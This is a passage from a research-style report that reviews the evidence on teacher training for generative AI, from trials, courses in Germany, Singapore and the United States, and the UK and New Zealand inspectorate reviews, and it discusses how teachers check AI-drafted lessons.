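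Teachers will keep weekly diaries until late May, and about half will share lesson materials so that researchers can assess their quality. Researchers will also observe some lessons, which could show whether a well-presented worksheet suited the class. If the departments with the guide save more time without losing quality, the guide is the likely reason, since both groups can use the same software.

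The Copilot trial's design has two weaknesses. The first is that departments in the same college may share the guide, which would make its effect look smaller than it is. The trial will pay colleges £100 if teachers do not share the guide, whereas Roy and colleagues randomised whole schools in the ChatGPT trial to avoid this problem. The second weakness is that the Behavioural Insights Team wrote the guide and will also run the evaluation. NFER, by contrast, had developed neither ChatGPT nor Aila.

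In the United States, the American Institutes for Research is preparing a randomised trial of AI training modules for teachers in the 2026–27 school year. It is meant to measure outcomes for both teachers and students, so unlike the Copilot trial, it could show whether any benefit of the training reaches students.

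## Evaluations of AI training for teachers

Until randomised trials report their results, the evidence on AI courses for teachers comes mostly from before-and-after studies, in which researchers give the same people a questionnaire at the start and end of a course. The questionnaires measure teachers' knowledge and confidence. It is harder to measure whether teachers get better at adapting AI-generated lessons, and many courses give adaptation little attention.

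### From a single session to a multi-week course

*How Should AI Shape Teacher Education?* (Sparks, 2026) reports that school districts still provide most of the AI training that teachers in the United States receive. CRPE, an American education research centre, follows a group of districts that adopted AI early. Learning Forward's *Data points* (2025) reports that 86 per cent of them offered teachers training in the 2025–26 school year, up from 63 per cent a year before. But the group grew from 40 districts to 79, so part of the rise may come from new members that already offered training.

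Most American educators have now had some AI training, according to *Teachers Pinpoint What's Missing in Professional Development About AI* (Langreo, 2026), but much of it only covers saving time. At a Connecticut high school that Heubeck describes, administrators introduced teachers to AI for planning lessons, scheduling and writing emails to parents. The principal, Anthony Salutari, found it harder to get beyond AI as an "efficiency tool". Jessica Garner of ISTE+ASCD told Heubeck that this is common. She wants courses to cover how AI can help teachers differentiate instruction and follow students' thinking as they work.

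A session on saving time can still help teachers adapt materials if they practise describing their class in a prompt. It helps much less with finding the faults in a well-written draft.

Some short courses leave the work of curation to people other than the teachers. The three hours of training in Karnataka were probably enough for teachers to learn how to operate the tool, but would have been very little for a teacher who also had to do the curators' work.

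In June 2025, England's Department for Education published free AI training materials that school staff can work through alone or together, without a trainer. They were written by the Chiltern Learning Trust, which runs schools, and the Chartered College of Teaching, a professional body. The modules introduce AI, explain how to write prompts, cover safety and give examples of how schools use the tools. This is a cheap way to reach every school, but because the modules are for all subjects and ages, a chemistry teacher is only advised to check a draft against the syllabus and gets no feedback from them on the result.

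Longer events give teachers time to practice. Education Week's *What Teacher PD on AI Should Look Like* (2024) describes a two-day conference that the Wichita, Kansas, school district planned with a local university. Teachers would spend the first day learning about AI and the second designing lessons in groups of four, with an AI tool as the fifth member. Colleagues can challenge a poor suggestion immediately, but a group drawn from several schools would have no single class to plan for.

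Coaching within a subject team would solve that problem, because colleagues who teach the same syllabus can check each other's corrections. The educators whom Nucci interviewed asked for this kind of help, and some of it already happens informally. Mariely Sanchez, a fourth-grade teacher who appears in Route Fifty's *Will new AI academy help teachers or just improve tech’s bottom line?* (2025), picked out difficult standards that her students needed to practise and had AI write assignments on them. She then spent part of her summer helping colleagues learn about AI. Her method starts from the curriculum and her students' weak points, which a bare prompt leaves out. But evaluators have mostly studied taught courses, so the case for coaching is based on what teachers say they want and on common sense.

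### The National Academy for AI Instruction

In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers, or AFT, a union with 1.8 million members, announced a National Academy for AI Instruction in New York. Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic are its partners. The academy has 23 million dollars for five years and aims to train 400,000 teachers, according to Sparks (2026), in *Teachers Move Beyond AI Basics to More Sophisticated Instructional Uses*. That works out at

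23,000,000 / 400,000 = 57.50 dollars per teacher.

In the Bogotá trial, support alone cost about 820 dollars per teacher. Unless the academy gets more money, it will have to rely on cheaper methods. It offers free webinars and has teachers train other teachers, with limited help from the developers.

Some of its training is ambitious. On 18 March 2026, about 50 teachers met in New York to learn how to build agents, AI tools that carry out multi-step tasks. Jing Liang Guan, a science teacher in Brooklyn, wanted an agent to check his lessons for gaps in content and confusing wording. Yasheema Cook, whose 12th-grade students have autism, intellectual disabilities and other needs, was developing agents to differentiate her lessons. She said she could use students' daily progress to adjust the lessons over the week.

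Both projects are much closer to adapting materials than a session on emails is. Guan reverses the usual roles by starting with his own lesson and having AI look for faults. Cook supplies information that isn't in any curriculum document. She and others found it hard to decide how much to tell a tool about students' disabilities, because more detail makes the tool's help more useful but puts privacy at risk. New York City's schools had not yet published the guidance they planned to release that month.

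Teachers at the session said that agents worked best when tasks had clear rules and teachers could direct the AI to trusted sources. Matching a lesson to a national standard fits those conditions better than adapting it to a class of thirty children. Some experts also told Sparks that an agent that writes letters to parents could make teachers less likely to remember important details about their students. If so, an agent that differentiates lessons could have a similar effect, and teachers need those details to judge whether a task will work.

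Fifty people are a tiny fraction of 400,000, and those who volunteer to build agents are presumably more skilled with AI than most of their colleagues. The union and its partners do not appear to have published an evaluation. Attendance figures alone would not show whether teachers who watched a webinar became better at adapting worksheets.

### Training paid for by AI developers

Companies that pay for training have an interest in what teachers learn from it. Route Fifty's *National AI training hub for educators to open* (2025) reported at the academy's launch that the companies would gain a "wealth of information" about how to adapt their products to classrooms. Peña Bedesem of Kent State University, who helped lead work on a new framework for teacher education, criticized training more broadly, telling Sparks that it has often been developed jointly with AI industry groups and has focused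 on particular platforms or prompts.

For adaptation, that emphasis matters more than who the sponsor is. A course on one company's chatbot can teach teachers to describe their class in the prompt, a skill that carries over to any other chatbot. But the sponsor has less reason to teach them when to use an existing worksheet instead of the chatbot.

The union answers that teachers need training to have a say. Its president, Randi Weingarten, told Sparks that educators want to be "in the driver's seat for AI", ahead of the companies, the districts and the technology. *National Academy for AI Instruction*, the academy's page on Share My Lesson, the union's site for teaching resources, describes the training as built by teachers.

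The union has also negotiated with its funders. In September 2026, AFT (2026) announced a safety and privacy standard with its New York affiliate and Microsoft. The union says the standard establishes legally enforceable protections in schools and described it as a response to the lack of meaningful federal and state rules. *Education Week* reports that Anthropic has also agreed to safeguards that a teachers' union demanded for Claude for Teachers. A hostile far-left article, World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026), objects that the union signed the standard with Microsoft, which funds its academy.

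The objection has some merit, because a union that depends on a company's money may find it harder to reject a weak agreement. However, the union got a promise of enforceable terms from a company that could have offered only training. But privacy contracts have little effect on whether courses favour the funders' products. Jennifer Watters, a third-grade teacher at the March session, had recently switched from ChatGPT to Claude over data privacy concerns, though both products belong to companies that fund the academy.

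An outside researcher could examine the question fairly easily by recording how much of each session covers a particular product, how much covers checking its output, and whether trainers ever recommend not using AI. Without such a record, the funding justifies a close look at the courses but is not evidence that they are poor.

Public money is also going to AI training. An April 2025 executive order gave it priority, and much of the more than $1.7 billion in federal grants for teacher training now favours preparing teachers to use AI, according to Sparks. This funding reduces schools' dependence on developers, although a district could spend its grant on a course that a developer helped to write.

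### A four-week course for German teachers

*Teacher training in the age of AI* (Lademann, Henze and colleagues, 2026), one of the larger evaluations, comes from Germany and examines an online course from fobizz, a platform for teachers' professional development. The course ran in early 2024, early summer 2024 and early 2025.

The training began with a compulsory live webinar. Over the next three weeks, teachers worked through a core module called "ChatGPT & fobizz AI in Your Classroom", which covered how generative AI works, how to write prompts, data protection and ethics. They could also take units on machine learning or inclusive education and attend workshops. Each teacher had to submit a project by day 21, either a custom AI assistant or a plan for a 45- to 90-minute lesson using AI. Those who finished everything received a certificate for 20 hours of training.

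The main results cover 436 teachers who answered eight questions about their use of AI and attitudes to it. In the two 2024 runs, 291 of them also took a 30-question AI literacy test before and after the course. The effect sizes below are changes measured in standard deviations.

| Measure | Change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Test of AI literacy | From 13.15 to 15.13 correct answers | 0.37 |
| "I feel well-prepared to integrate AI technologies into my teaching" | More agreement | 1.65 |
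| "I use AI to help create my lessons and teaching materials" | More agreement | 1.32 |
| "I regularly use AI in my daily life" | More agreement | 1.07 |
| "I use AI to support assessments or grading" | More agreement | 0.67 |
| AI is an opportunity to support students | More agreement | 0.50 |
| AI in schools is more of a threat than an opportunity | More agreement | 0.42 |
| AI will replace teachers | More agreement | 0.25 |

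Teachers answered two more questions correctly than before but still got only half of them right. Their sense of being prepared rose more than four times as much, measured in standard deviations. If both measures followed a bell curve, a typical teacher would have moved from the middle of the original group to about the 64th percentile on the test and the 95th on feeling prepared. The comparison is rough because feeling prepared was measured with a single statement with four possible answers, which does not follow a bell curve, and because the two groups of teachers only partly overlap. But it fits the weak link between self-ratings and test scores in other studies.

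The course probably taught more than the test could detect. Lademann and colleagues point out that one of the ethics questions was about predictive policing, which has no obvious connection with teaching. Their description of the test also doesn't suggest that it covers prompts or lesson plans, which took up much of the course.

The rise in reported use is hard to interpret for a different reason. To earn the certificate, teachers had to plan a lesson involving AI or build an assistant, and they completed the second questionnaire immediately afterwards. A teacher could truthfully agree more strongly with "I use AI to help create my lessons" because of the coursework, even if they never used AI that way again. Lademann and colleagues acknowledge that they have no long-term data.

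Teachers also became somewhat more worried about AI. Lademann and colleagues suggest that the teachers may have learned to judge the risks better, which is plausible. They also write that the course moderated existing fears, but worry increased in their own data.

They do not report how many teachers dropped out. They left out anyone who had not completed the questionnaires both before and after the course, and they do not give the number who began. If *p* is the share of starters who took both tests,

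average gain of all starters = *p* × 1.98 + (1 − *p*) × average gain of the others.

If 60 per cent of the teachers took both tests and the rest learned nothing, the average gain would be about 1.2 questions. The true figure could be higher or lower, because some teachers may have finished the course but skipped the second test.

The evaluation also had no comparison group. Teachers took the same test twice within about a month, so some may have remembered questions or looked up the answers. They may also have read about AI in the news or tried new tools at school. Since fobizz ran the course twice in 2024, the organisers could have created a comparison group without turning anyone away, by randomly assigning willing applicants to the first or second run and testing everyone when the first run ended.

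The teachers were volunteers. Many taught mathematics (152) or computer science (73), although 194 taught no science, technology or mathematics subject. Reluctant teachers whose schools required the course might gain less from it than volunteers, or they might gain more, because beginners have more to learn.

The concern about funding from developers applies less strongly to this evaluation. The course came from a company whose AI tools appear in the title of the core module, but the evaluators work at the University of Cologne and declare that they had no outside funding or commercial ties.

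### Action plans in Singapore

A smaller study looked at what teachers wrote as well as how they rated themselves. Looi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing educators for the AI-enhanced future*, report on 19 teachers in middle management who took an 18-hour course at Singapore's National Institute of Education. The course ran for six weekly sessions between January and March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. The teachers had time off from their usual duties to attend.

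The teachers learned how AI systems work, trained a simple image classifier, tried ChatGPT and discussed ethics. They also designed lesson plans that used AI tools for their own subject and year group. This exercise came closest to addressing curriculum fit, but Looi and colleagues report no analysis of the plans.

The teachers rated themselves on 27 statements, from 1 to 7. Average ratings for combining AI with subject knowledge and teaching rose from 3.7 to 5.7, and for ethics from 3.6 to 6.0. These are large increases, but the figures have problems. One item's average before the course was 5.4, and 19 whole-number ratings cannot produce that:

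19 × 5.4 = 102.6.

Every item average in the table is a multiple of 0.1, so the questionnaire results seem to come from only ten people, about half of the class.

One apparent setback is probably a misprint. Looi and colleagues report that teachers' ratings of their ability to monitor students' learning with AI fell from 4.0 to 2.7, and suggest that teachers may have found this use less relevant or too difficult. But they also report an average of 5.97 for the group of seven statements that includes this one. A rating of 5.7 would produce that average, while 2.7 would produce 5.54.

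In the final week, each teacher wrote a 1,000-word plan for using AI at their school. Looi and colleagues analysed four of these plans for knowledge of AI, practical use and ethical judgement. Two were by teachers with higher self-ratings, Woody and Betty, and two by teachers with lower ones, Nick and Tony. Woody planned for AI to identify misconceptions in mathematics and give feedback on lessons. Betty wanted teachers to make the final decision on every mark that AI suggested. Nick concentrated on face recognition at doors, attendance records and adaptive tests. Tony, according to the researchers, relied on general statements about AI revolutionising schools.

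Looi and colleagues conclude that teachers with higher self-ratings were better at integrating AI. Four plans are too few to support that conclusion, particularly since the "higher" pair, Betty and Woody, barely stood out from the class. Betty's main score was 5.71, compared with a class average of 5.70, and Woody was below average on one of the five scales. The researchers also do not say whether they coded the plans without knowing the writers' ratings.

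The plans are still informative. A school leader who can foresee unfair marking has learned something useful, though noticing that a question is two years too hard is a different skill. Looi and colleagues acknowledge that they studied what teachers say and write, and did not check whether anyone carried out a plan. They recommend classroom observation and tests based on realistic scenarios.

### AI in initial teacher education

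Unlike most courses for serving teachers, university programmes can spread training over several years, but they were slow to introduce AI. In 2024, CRPE surveyed leaders of American schools of education for *AI is Evolving, but Teacher Prep is Lagging* and found that most schools were only beginning to include AI in their courses. The EdWeek Research Center surveyed instructors in these programmes from mid-August to early September 2026 for *AI and Teacher Preparation* (2026). By November 2026, Klein reported, most programmes offered at least some instruction in AI, which could mean anything from one lecture to a course like Jered Borup's at George Mason University in Virginia, on the benefits and drawbacks of AI in schools.

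AACTE, an association of more than 500 American programmes, published a framework for this instruction in August 2026. It calls for explicit training in ethics and policy, in practical skills such as evaluating student work made with AI, in the weaknesses of AI and its effects on thinking, and in professional judgement. It contains no sample curriculum or standards, so each university must decide what a future history teacher should do with a generated lesson. Anne Tapp Jaksa, a contributor to the framework quoted by Sparks, says that if a trainee can generate a polished lesson plan, the plan may no longer show the trainee's own reasoning.

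AACTE also wants trainees to be able to refuse to use AI and still qualify. *Here's What Aspiring Teachers Think of Using AI for Instruction* (Klein, 2026) reports that many future teachers doubt the value of the tools, so the proposal could affect many trainees. Sceptics may well read AI drafts more carefully than enthusiasts do, but those who never practise on such drafts in training might first encounter one when a school gives them a generated scheme of work.

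Most research on AI courses for trainee teachers has the same limits as research on courses for serving teachers. Han (2025), in *Improving pre-service teachers’ AI competencies*, surveyed 79 trainees in Shanghai who had taken AI courses. They rated their awareness of AI and ethics fairly high, and their practical skills, problem-solving and use of AI in teaching lower. Trainees who found the courses more helpful tended to rate themselves as more competent. Han calls the study quasi-experimental in the title, but this result is a correlation between two sets of opinions from the same people, and a trainee who enjoys the subject is likely to rate both the courses and themselves generously.

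*Integrating AI Competencies Into Teacher Education Programs* (Eguchi, George and colleagues, 2026) describes courses in which trainees worked on actual drafts. At a university in central Texas, 30 undergraduates with no prior training in the tools used ChatGPT and Google Bard to generate lesson plans on set topics. They worked in small groups that included both beginners and more experienced trainees. The groups evaluated and revised the plans, and instructors assessed the final versions with a rubric. Each trainee then wrote a reflection.

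Beginners tended to keep activities that looked fun, even when these did not serve the lesson's objective. The more experienced trainees chose among suggestions by considering what students were supposed to learn. Neither group had been taught to use the tools, so the difference probably came from what they already knew about teaching. This is consistent with the fractions lesson, where most corrections depended on knowledge of the subject, curriculum or students.

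However, the evidence from Eguchi and colleagues is descriptive. They report no rubric scores and do not say how many faults the drafts contained or how many the trainees fixed. A score for a group's plan could not have distinguished beginners from experienced trainees, because they worked in the same groups.

At a rural university in Virginia, AI training for student teachers builds over three stages. In an early course on human development, students help to write a policy on AI and discuss why they will not use it in their assignments. Third-year students examine bias and privacy and evaluate tools. In their final year, they write lesson plans, refine them with a custom chatbot that acts as a coach, and keep memos explaining their decisions. The memos are a sensible answer to Tapp Jaksa's problem because a lecturer can see why a trainee accepted one suggestion and rejected another, although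 trainees could invent these explanations afterwards, possibly using a chatbot.

The Virginia sequence delays the use of AI in assignments until trainees know something about children and teaching. Eguchi and colleagues also describe a guide that lets lecturers choose when to introduce AI. Trainees can use it to brainstorm before they learn a topic, or they can criticise a generated lesson afterwards. Waiting until afterwards seems better for adaptation, because trainees who know what a good fractions lesson looks like can compare the draft with it. Lecturers who tried the guide were enthusiastic, but nobody has compared the two orders.

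### What the systematic reviews conclude

Systematic reviews collect many such studies but are limited to what the original researchers measured. *Empowering teachers with artificial intelligence literacy* covers 19 studies of training from 2015 to 2024. It concludes that courses generally have positive effects but lack a shared framework, vary widely in design and rely on indirect methods of assessment.

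Indirect assessment weakens the favourable conclusion. If most researchers ask teachers whether they feel more capable, as the German and Singaporean researchers did, combining their studies gives stronger evidence only about how capable teachers feel. It would not show whether a course had raised teachers' confidence without changing their lessons.

The larger review, Aravantinos, Lavidas and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in K-12 Education*, covers 43 studies with more than 7,500 teachers. It appeared in January 2026, but its search covered work published online by the end of 2024, and 31 of the studies are dated that year, so many of the teachers would have been using the chatbots of 2023 or early 2024. More studies came from China, the United States and Turkey than from any other country, and only two came from Africa.

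Aravantinos and colleagues conclude that besides technical training, teachers also need knowledge of teaching methods, positive attitudes, support from their schools and continuing training. Communities of practice, in which colleagues share examples and solve problems together, came up often, as did practice in writing prompts. An earlier review of 14 publications, which they cite, similarly found that courses should develop teachers' ability to teach with AI instead of concentrating on AI itself.

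These recommendations are reasonable, and they match what the educators in Nucci's interviews wanted. But Aravantinos and colleagues grouped findings by theme and did not estimate how well courses work. A theme can appear often because many teachers want something or because many researchers ask about it. The review therefore cannot show that adding a community of practice to a technical course produces better lessons.

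Neither review's main conclusions depend on how many studies measured classroom practice. None of the evaluations from Germany, Singapore and Shanghai measured it. The researchers in Germany and Singapore acknowledge this and call for lesson observations.

### Whether courses teach and score adaptation

A course would address adaptation directly if it asked teachers to revise an AI-generated draft for their own syllabus and class, and then had someone evaluate their changes. Several courses include part of this.

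| Course | What teachers produced | For their own class? | What evaluators judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| German online course | A lesson plan using AI, or an AI assistant | Left to the teacher | Knowledge of AI and attitudes; organisers reviewed projects for the certificate |
| Singapore course | Lesson plans and a plan for the school | For their subject, year group or school | Self-ratings and four school plans |
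| Central Texas | Revised versions of generated lesson plans | No, for set topics | Final plans, with a rubric but no published scores |
| Virginia | Lesson plans refined with a chatbot | Not specified | No published scores |
| ShaIA programme in Bogotá | Generated plans based on a description of the class | Yes | Students' mathematics |

The Texas activity included revision and a rubric, but the trainees had no class of their own. In Bogotá, teachers described real classes, and the researchers measured what students learned. Student learning matters more than worksheet quality, but measuring it does not show whether teachers improved the drafts they received. None of these evaluations includes a published score for the revisions.

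Even the German projects may have involved little adaptation. A "lesson plan using AI" can be a lesson that AI drafted or one in which students use a chatbot, and the teacher may have written the second kind without AI. The organisers reviewed each project before issuing a certificate. Lesson plans went into a public gallery, so researchers could score the finished plans against the curriculum of the relevant German state, but they would need the original drafts to tell what the teachers had changed.

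Saving the AI-generated draft would let markers score it and the teacher's revision with the same rubric, without knowing which was which. Researchers would also have to compare teachers who had taken the course with similar teachers who had not, all starting from the same draft, because experienced teachers will improve a poor lesson with or without training.

Marking would take time, which may be why evaluators prefer questionnaires. If one marker needed half an hour for each version, a sample of 100 teachers would take

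100 × 2 × 0.5 = 100 hours,

or 200 hours with a second marker to check the first. A questionnaire costs almost nothing to score. For a programme that plans to train 400,000 teachers, though, 200 hours is a small expense, and a course could collect the drafts simply by asking participants to hand in both versions.

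## Reviews of teachers' AI use by inspectorates, ministries and researchers

Inspectors can visit schools and ask to see teachers' planning, which evaluators of training courses rarely do. Since 2025, three inspectorates have reviewed how schools use AI: Ofsted in England (*‘The biggest risk is doing nothing’*, 2025), Estyn in Wales (*A New Era*, 2025) and the Education Review Office (ERO) in New Zealand (*Ready or not*, 2026).

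| | Ofsted | Estyn | ERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fieldwork | January and February 2025 | January to March 2025 | First school term of 2026 |
| Schools | 21 early adopters, including colleges and groups of schools | 21 schools, most of which had reported positive use of AI | Eight case-study schools |
| Staff survey | None | 324 people who chose to reply | 859 teachers and 472 leaders |
| Evidence of practice | Online interviews, mostly with senior leaders | Interviews, pupils' work, policies and teachers' planning | Interviews, focus groups and visits |

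### Early adopters in England

The Department for Education commissioned Ofsted's study. Ofsted found its early adopters through the department's recommendations, its own regional knowledge and suggestions from leaders it had already interviewed. It defined early adopters as places where leaders had supported staff in using generative AI for at least 12 months, but according to its list, two of the 21 had started in March 2024 or later, less than a year before the interviews.

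Leaders described teachers using AI to plan lessons, adapt resources and write quizzes. At one college, staff translated slides and assessments for Syrian students and generated a glossary in Arabic. Another college turned the slides from a full lesson into a ten-minute podcast for young carers who had missed it. At a secondary school, teaching assistants typed a pupil's needs and level of understanding into an AI tool, which adapted the worksheet, learning objective and success criteria.

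Ofsted warns that adaptations like these can help a pupil past an immediate barrier without removing it. A pupil who only receives texts at their current reading age may fall further behind, and a short podcast may leave out part of a concept. In the teaching assistants' example, the tool changed the objective as well as the wording, so unless somebody compares the new objective with the original, the pupil may be learning something easier than the rest of the class.

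Leaders knew that AI tools might not fit their curriculum. A senior manager at a multi-academy trust (a group of schools under one management) told Ofsted that general chatbots "do not know your curriculum", where pupils are in it or which misconceptions are typical. Five of the 21 organisations were developing chatbots for pupils, and two of these were trusts with a strongly centralised curriculum. Chatbots developed in the same way could help teachers draft lessons.

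Ofsted found that most leaders judged AI by asking staff and students about it or by tracking how much staff used it. It called for more research on what improves pupils' knowledge but made no detailed recommendations on checking or training. Its inspectors can consider how AI affects pupils, but they do not evaluate AI tools. According to Tes, they may ask what a school has done about the risk of bias.

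### What inspectors saw in Wales

Estyn looked more closely at teaching. Its inspectors spoke to teachers, support staff and pupils as well as leaders, and examined planning documents. Teachers said they treated AI output as a starting point and edited it before use.

Some teachers included information about their pupils in their prompts. In one primary school, teachers generated mathematics challenges by specifying the skills each group needed. In another school, staff had AI write questions about misconceptions they had noticed that week. A nursery practitioner used AI to plan activities but not to make worksheets, because children of that age should be "learning through play, going outside and getting muddy".

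Estyn's survey included an open-ended question about challenges. More than 70 people, over a quarter of the about 258 respondents who had used generative AI at work, mentioned inaccurate content, the need for proofreading, or the wrong tone or level of difficulty. Others may have met the same faults without mentioning them. More than 40 found it hard to write good prompts, and around 15 complained of American spellings and examples. Staff in a few Welsh-medium schools said the tools produced poor Welsh.

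Estyn reports that staff in the most effective schools always used professional judgement to refine what AI produced. But it does not compare any AI drafts with the finished materials, so readers cannot tell how much teachers changed or which faults they missed.

Only 33 per cent of respondents had received any training on generative AI, and 77 per cent wanted training or more of it. Planned whole-school training seemed to make staff more confident, whereas informal sharing between colleagues made them curious but not much more confident. Teachers also worried that less experienced colleagues could come to rely on AI and lose the skill of linking activities to the next step in pupils' learning.

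The weakest area was personal data. Most schools (in Estyn's usage, at least 90 per cent) had not completed a data protection impact assessment, the formal process for identifying and managing risks to people's information. Many staff were unsure what counted as personal data.

One of Estyn's examples of effective practice raises a data protection concern. At Eirias High School, the coordinator for additional learning needs uses AI to summarise meetings with parents and outside agencies and to prepare referrals to mental health services. Estyn does not say whether the coordinator removes names first, although it says that staff at Bryn Celyn Primary School remove all personal identifiers before they analyse school data. It also states that it did not check any of its examples for compliance with data protection law, so a school that wants to copy the Eirias example would have to check this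 itself.

Estyn recommends national guidance with model policies, a national training programme, and preparation in AI for student teachers, but no method for checking a generated lesson against the Curriculum for Wales. It also tells schools to avoid AI in teaching unless they have clear evidence that it helps pupils. Ofsted had concluded a few months earlier that no such conclusive evidence existed, so a school that followed the recommendation strictly would have to give up many of the uses Estyn praises.

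*A new era*, the Welsh Government's response, promised a strategic framework, a policy template and more training, but gave no dates for them. Schools can already use Microsoft Copilot Chat and Adobe Express through Hwb, the national digital learning platform. Using these tools through Hwb is safer than using a personal chatbot account, but it does not show teachers whether a lesson fits their curriculum.

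### A broader review in New Zealand

A year later, ERO surveyed schools more widely than Ofsted or Estyn had. It found that 88 per cent of primary teachers and 82 per cent of secondary teachers used AI for their work. Of those who did, 79 per cent used it to create tailored resources and 65 per cent used it to plan lessons. Use did not differ clearly between schools in richer and poorer areas, urban and rural schools, or large and small schools, whereas earlier surveys in the United States found gaps.

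New Zealand was changing its curriculum at the time. Teachers used AI to break the new content into manageable steps and to make activities for classes that combine several year groups. This saves work, but some teachers therefore learned about the new requirements partly from a chatbot's summary. If the summary left something out, they would not discover the omission by checking the lesson against that same summary.

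Only 28 per cent of leaders said that their school had a policy on how teachers use AI for teaching. ERO's headline figure of seven in ten without a policy includes the 41 per cent who were writing one, so at most 31 per cent neither had a policy nor were writing one. Fifteen per cent of small schools had a policy, compared with 34 per cent of large ones.

National guidance had reached few teachers. Nearly half did not know about the Ministry of Education's guidance on AI, and another quarter knew about it but had not looked at it. Of the 27 per cent who had seen it, 64 per cent found it useful:

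0.27 × 0.64 = 0.17

So about one teacher in six (13 per cent of primary teachers and 21 per cent of secondary teachers) had read the guidance and found it useful.

ERO made nine recommendations, including a national framework, a consistent policy on teachers' use of AI, targeted training and a study of whether the state could provide AI tools centrally. NZEI Te Riu Roa, the primary teachers' union, supported the framework but wanted teachers involved in writing it (*Teacher voice critical in developing national guidance on AI in education*, 2026).

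The review covered only English-medium schools. The ministry warns that AI may not properly reflect the Māori language or mātauranga Māori (Māori knowledge), and teachers in Māori-medium schools presumably meet this problem most often. Estyn's survey also received few replies from Welsh-medium schools. Both reviews therefore have the least evidence about classrooms where generated materials may need the most correction, as materials generated in Kannada did.

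### What early adopters reveal about ordinary schools

Reviews of early adopters can identify good ideas, but they provide little evidence of how common those ideas are. Ofsted cites a 2024 survey in which 69 per cent of UK teachers said their school had not implemented AI. In Estyn's survey, 62 per cent of respondents gave themselves the highest score for interest in using AI. Estyn warns that the respondents do not represent Welsh teachers as a whole. After the survey, it chose most of the schools it visited from among the respondents' schools.

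The weaknesses of these schools are probably more informative than their strengths. Many had an enthusiast on the staff, supportive leaders and time to experiment. If they still had no good way to judge whether AI helped pupils, an ordinary school using the same tools is unlikely to have one. But the fact that a keen teacher edits every draft is weak evidence that a tired teacher at another school does the same.

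Inspectors also depend on what teachers are willing to show them. On a visit announced in advance, they would miss an AI-generated worksheet if the teacher did not want to admit where it came from. In France, *L'intelligence artificielle dans les établissements scolaires, sur le plan administratif et pédagogique* (Montreuil, Volkwein and colleagues, 2025) is the general inspectorate's report to the education minister on AI in school administration and teaching. In 2026 CIANum, the French council on AI and digital technology, described the use of AI in schools as mostly hidden.

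### What guidance requires before materials reach students

New Zealand's guidance is the most direct about AI-generated materials. The ministry expects teachers to treat AI output as a draft, and to review and verify it before using it. The table compares this with the rules ERO describes for Australia and Ofsted describes for England.

| | New Zealand | Australia | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Teachers verify the content before use | In New South Wales, teachers must ensure that output from the state's own tool is accurate | Schools set their own rules |
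| Curriculum fit | Ministry warns that output may not suit local contexts | New South Wales designed its tool to align with curriculum outcomes | Department stresses the importance of the curriculum |
| Personal data | Schools should not upload personal or identifiable information | National framework covers privacy; the New South Wales tool keeps data in Australia | Schools must follow data protection law |
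| Responsibility | Teachers use professional judgement; schools write local rules | Teachers answer for accuracy; national framework covers accountability | Schools should establish clear accountability |

Neither ERO nor Ofsted mentions time set aside for the check or a list of steps for doing it. ERO describes New Zealand's guidance as high-level, and some school leaders there asked for practical help, such as a checklist of what an AI policy should contain.

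Without steps to follow, two conscientious teachers could interpret "verify" differently. In the Year 3 fractions lesson, one might recalculate 1/2 + 1/4, get 3/4 and approve the worksheet. The other might check the curriculum and find that the question belongs two years later. A usable procedure would at least separate working through the answers, reading the exact wording of the standard, comparing the lesson with what the class has already done, and considering which students could not do the lesson as written.

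Personal data has to be protected before a teacher sends the prompt. By the time the teacher reviews the finished worksheet, any name or diagnosis in the prompt has already gone to the AI company.

New Zealand is also making AI part of teachers' professional accountability. In its 2026 standards, the Teaching Council expects teachers to use technology, including AI, safely, ethically and in ways that support learning, but it does not require them to use AI. From 2027 the standards will be part of teachers' appraisals and the renewal of their practising certificates. Teachers could therefore have to account for how they use AI without having seen the ministry's advice on it.

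### Legal duties in Europe

In the British reviews, the clearest legal duty on schools is to comply with data protection law. The law applies as soon as a teacher gives an AI tool information that could identify a pupil or colleague, but it does not cover whether a lesson is correct or suits the class.

The European Union's AI Act classes particular educational uses of AI as high risk, such as deciding on admissions, evaluating students' learning and detecting cheating in tests. Ofsted writes that the Act classes all AI in education as high risk, which is too broad. Using a chatbot to draft a worksheet for a teacher to edit would not normally be one of the listed uses, so the monitoring and recording duties that Ofsted describes would not apply. Ofsted also contrasts Estonia's voluntary approach with the EU's, although Estonia belongs to the EU and is subject to the Act.

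Article 4 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required organisations that use AI systems to take measures to give their staff sufficient AI literacy. It began to apply in February 2025. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed instead that it and national governments be required to encourage such measures. Schools should therefore rely on the wording now in force, not on older summaries. Under either version, a school could train all its teachers in how language models work without anyone checking AI-generated lessons against the syllabus.

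### What research reviews add

Most academic reviews cover different questions, so they do not fill the gaps that inspectors leave. Mustafa, Tlili and colleagues (2024), whom Ofsted quotes, analysed 143 earlier literature reviews of AI in education. They concluded that AI's effect on learning is far from settled, especially in the long term, and that most studies are short, exploratory and confined to areas such as language and academic writing. Different reviews often include the same studies, so the findings of the 143 reviews are not all independent.

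Reviews that focus on teachers have other limits. Memarian and Doleck reviewed 72 studies on how researchers define AI literacy, and Aravantinos and colleagues reviewed 43 on training. Neither review was mainly about whether a generated lesson matched the curriculum after a teacher had edited it. Ofsted adds that much of the information about generative AI in education comes from the companies that develop the tools.

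The reviews include little evidence from poorer countries. Only two of Aravantinos and colleagues' studies came from Africa, and all three inspectorates work in rich countries with established curricula and data protection laws. The Karnataka study is a rare large exception, and its main difficulties (translation, handwritten plans and one teacher for several classes) hardly appear in the European reviews. Guidance that a Welsh school can follow by logging in to a national platform may be of little use to a school with only one shared computer.

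### Is the teacher's check enough?

Most of this guidance relies on teachers to catch what the software gets wrong, and there are good reasons for this. Only the class teacher knows that half the class missed Thursday's lesson, or that one child cannot tell red from green. Teachers have also always had to judge borrowed worksheets, and they can correct a mistake in one the next day. Teachers in New Zealand told ERO that they were most confident using AI for planning and resources, where they can easily review the output, and more cautious about assessment, where errors matter more. In the English trial of Aila, reviewers found that resources from teachers who had the tool were no worse than those from other teachers, which is at least consistent with teachers checking the output effectively.

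The objection is that this gives teachers extra work and the blame for errors, often without the training or time to prevent them. In the English trial of ChatGPT, teachers saved about 25 minutes a week. Adding a formal five-minute check to the checking they already did would have used up all of that time for a teacher who generated five resources a week. Some teachers who avoid AI told Teacher Tapp that they expected checking to cancel out the time saved.

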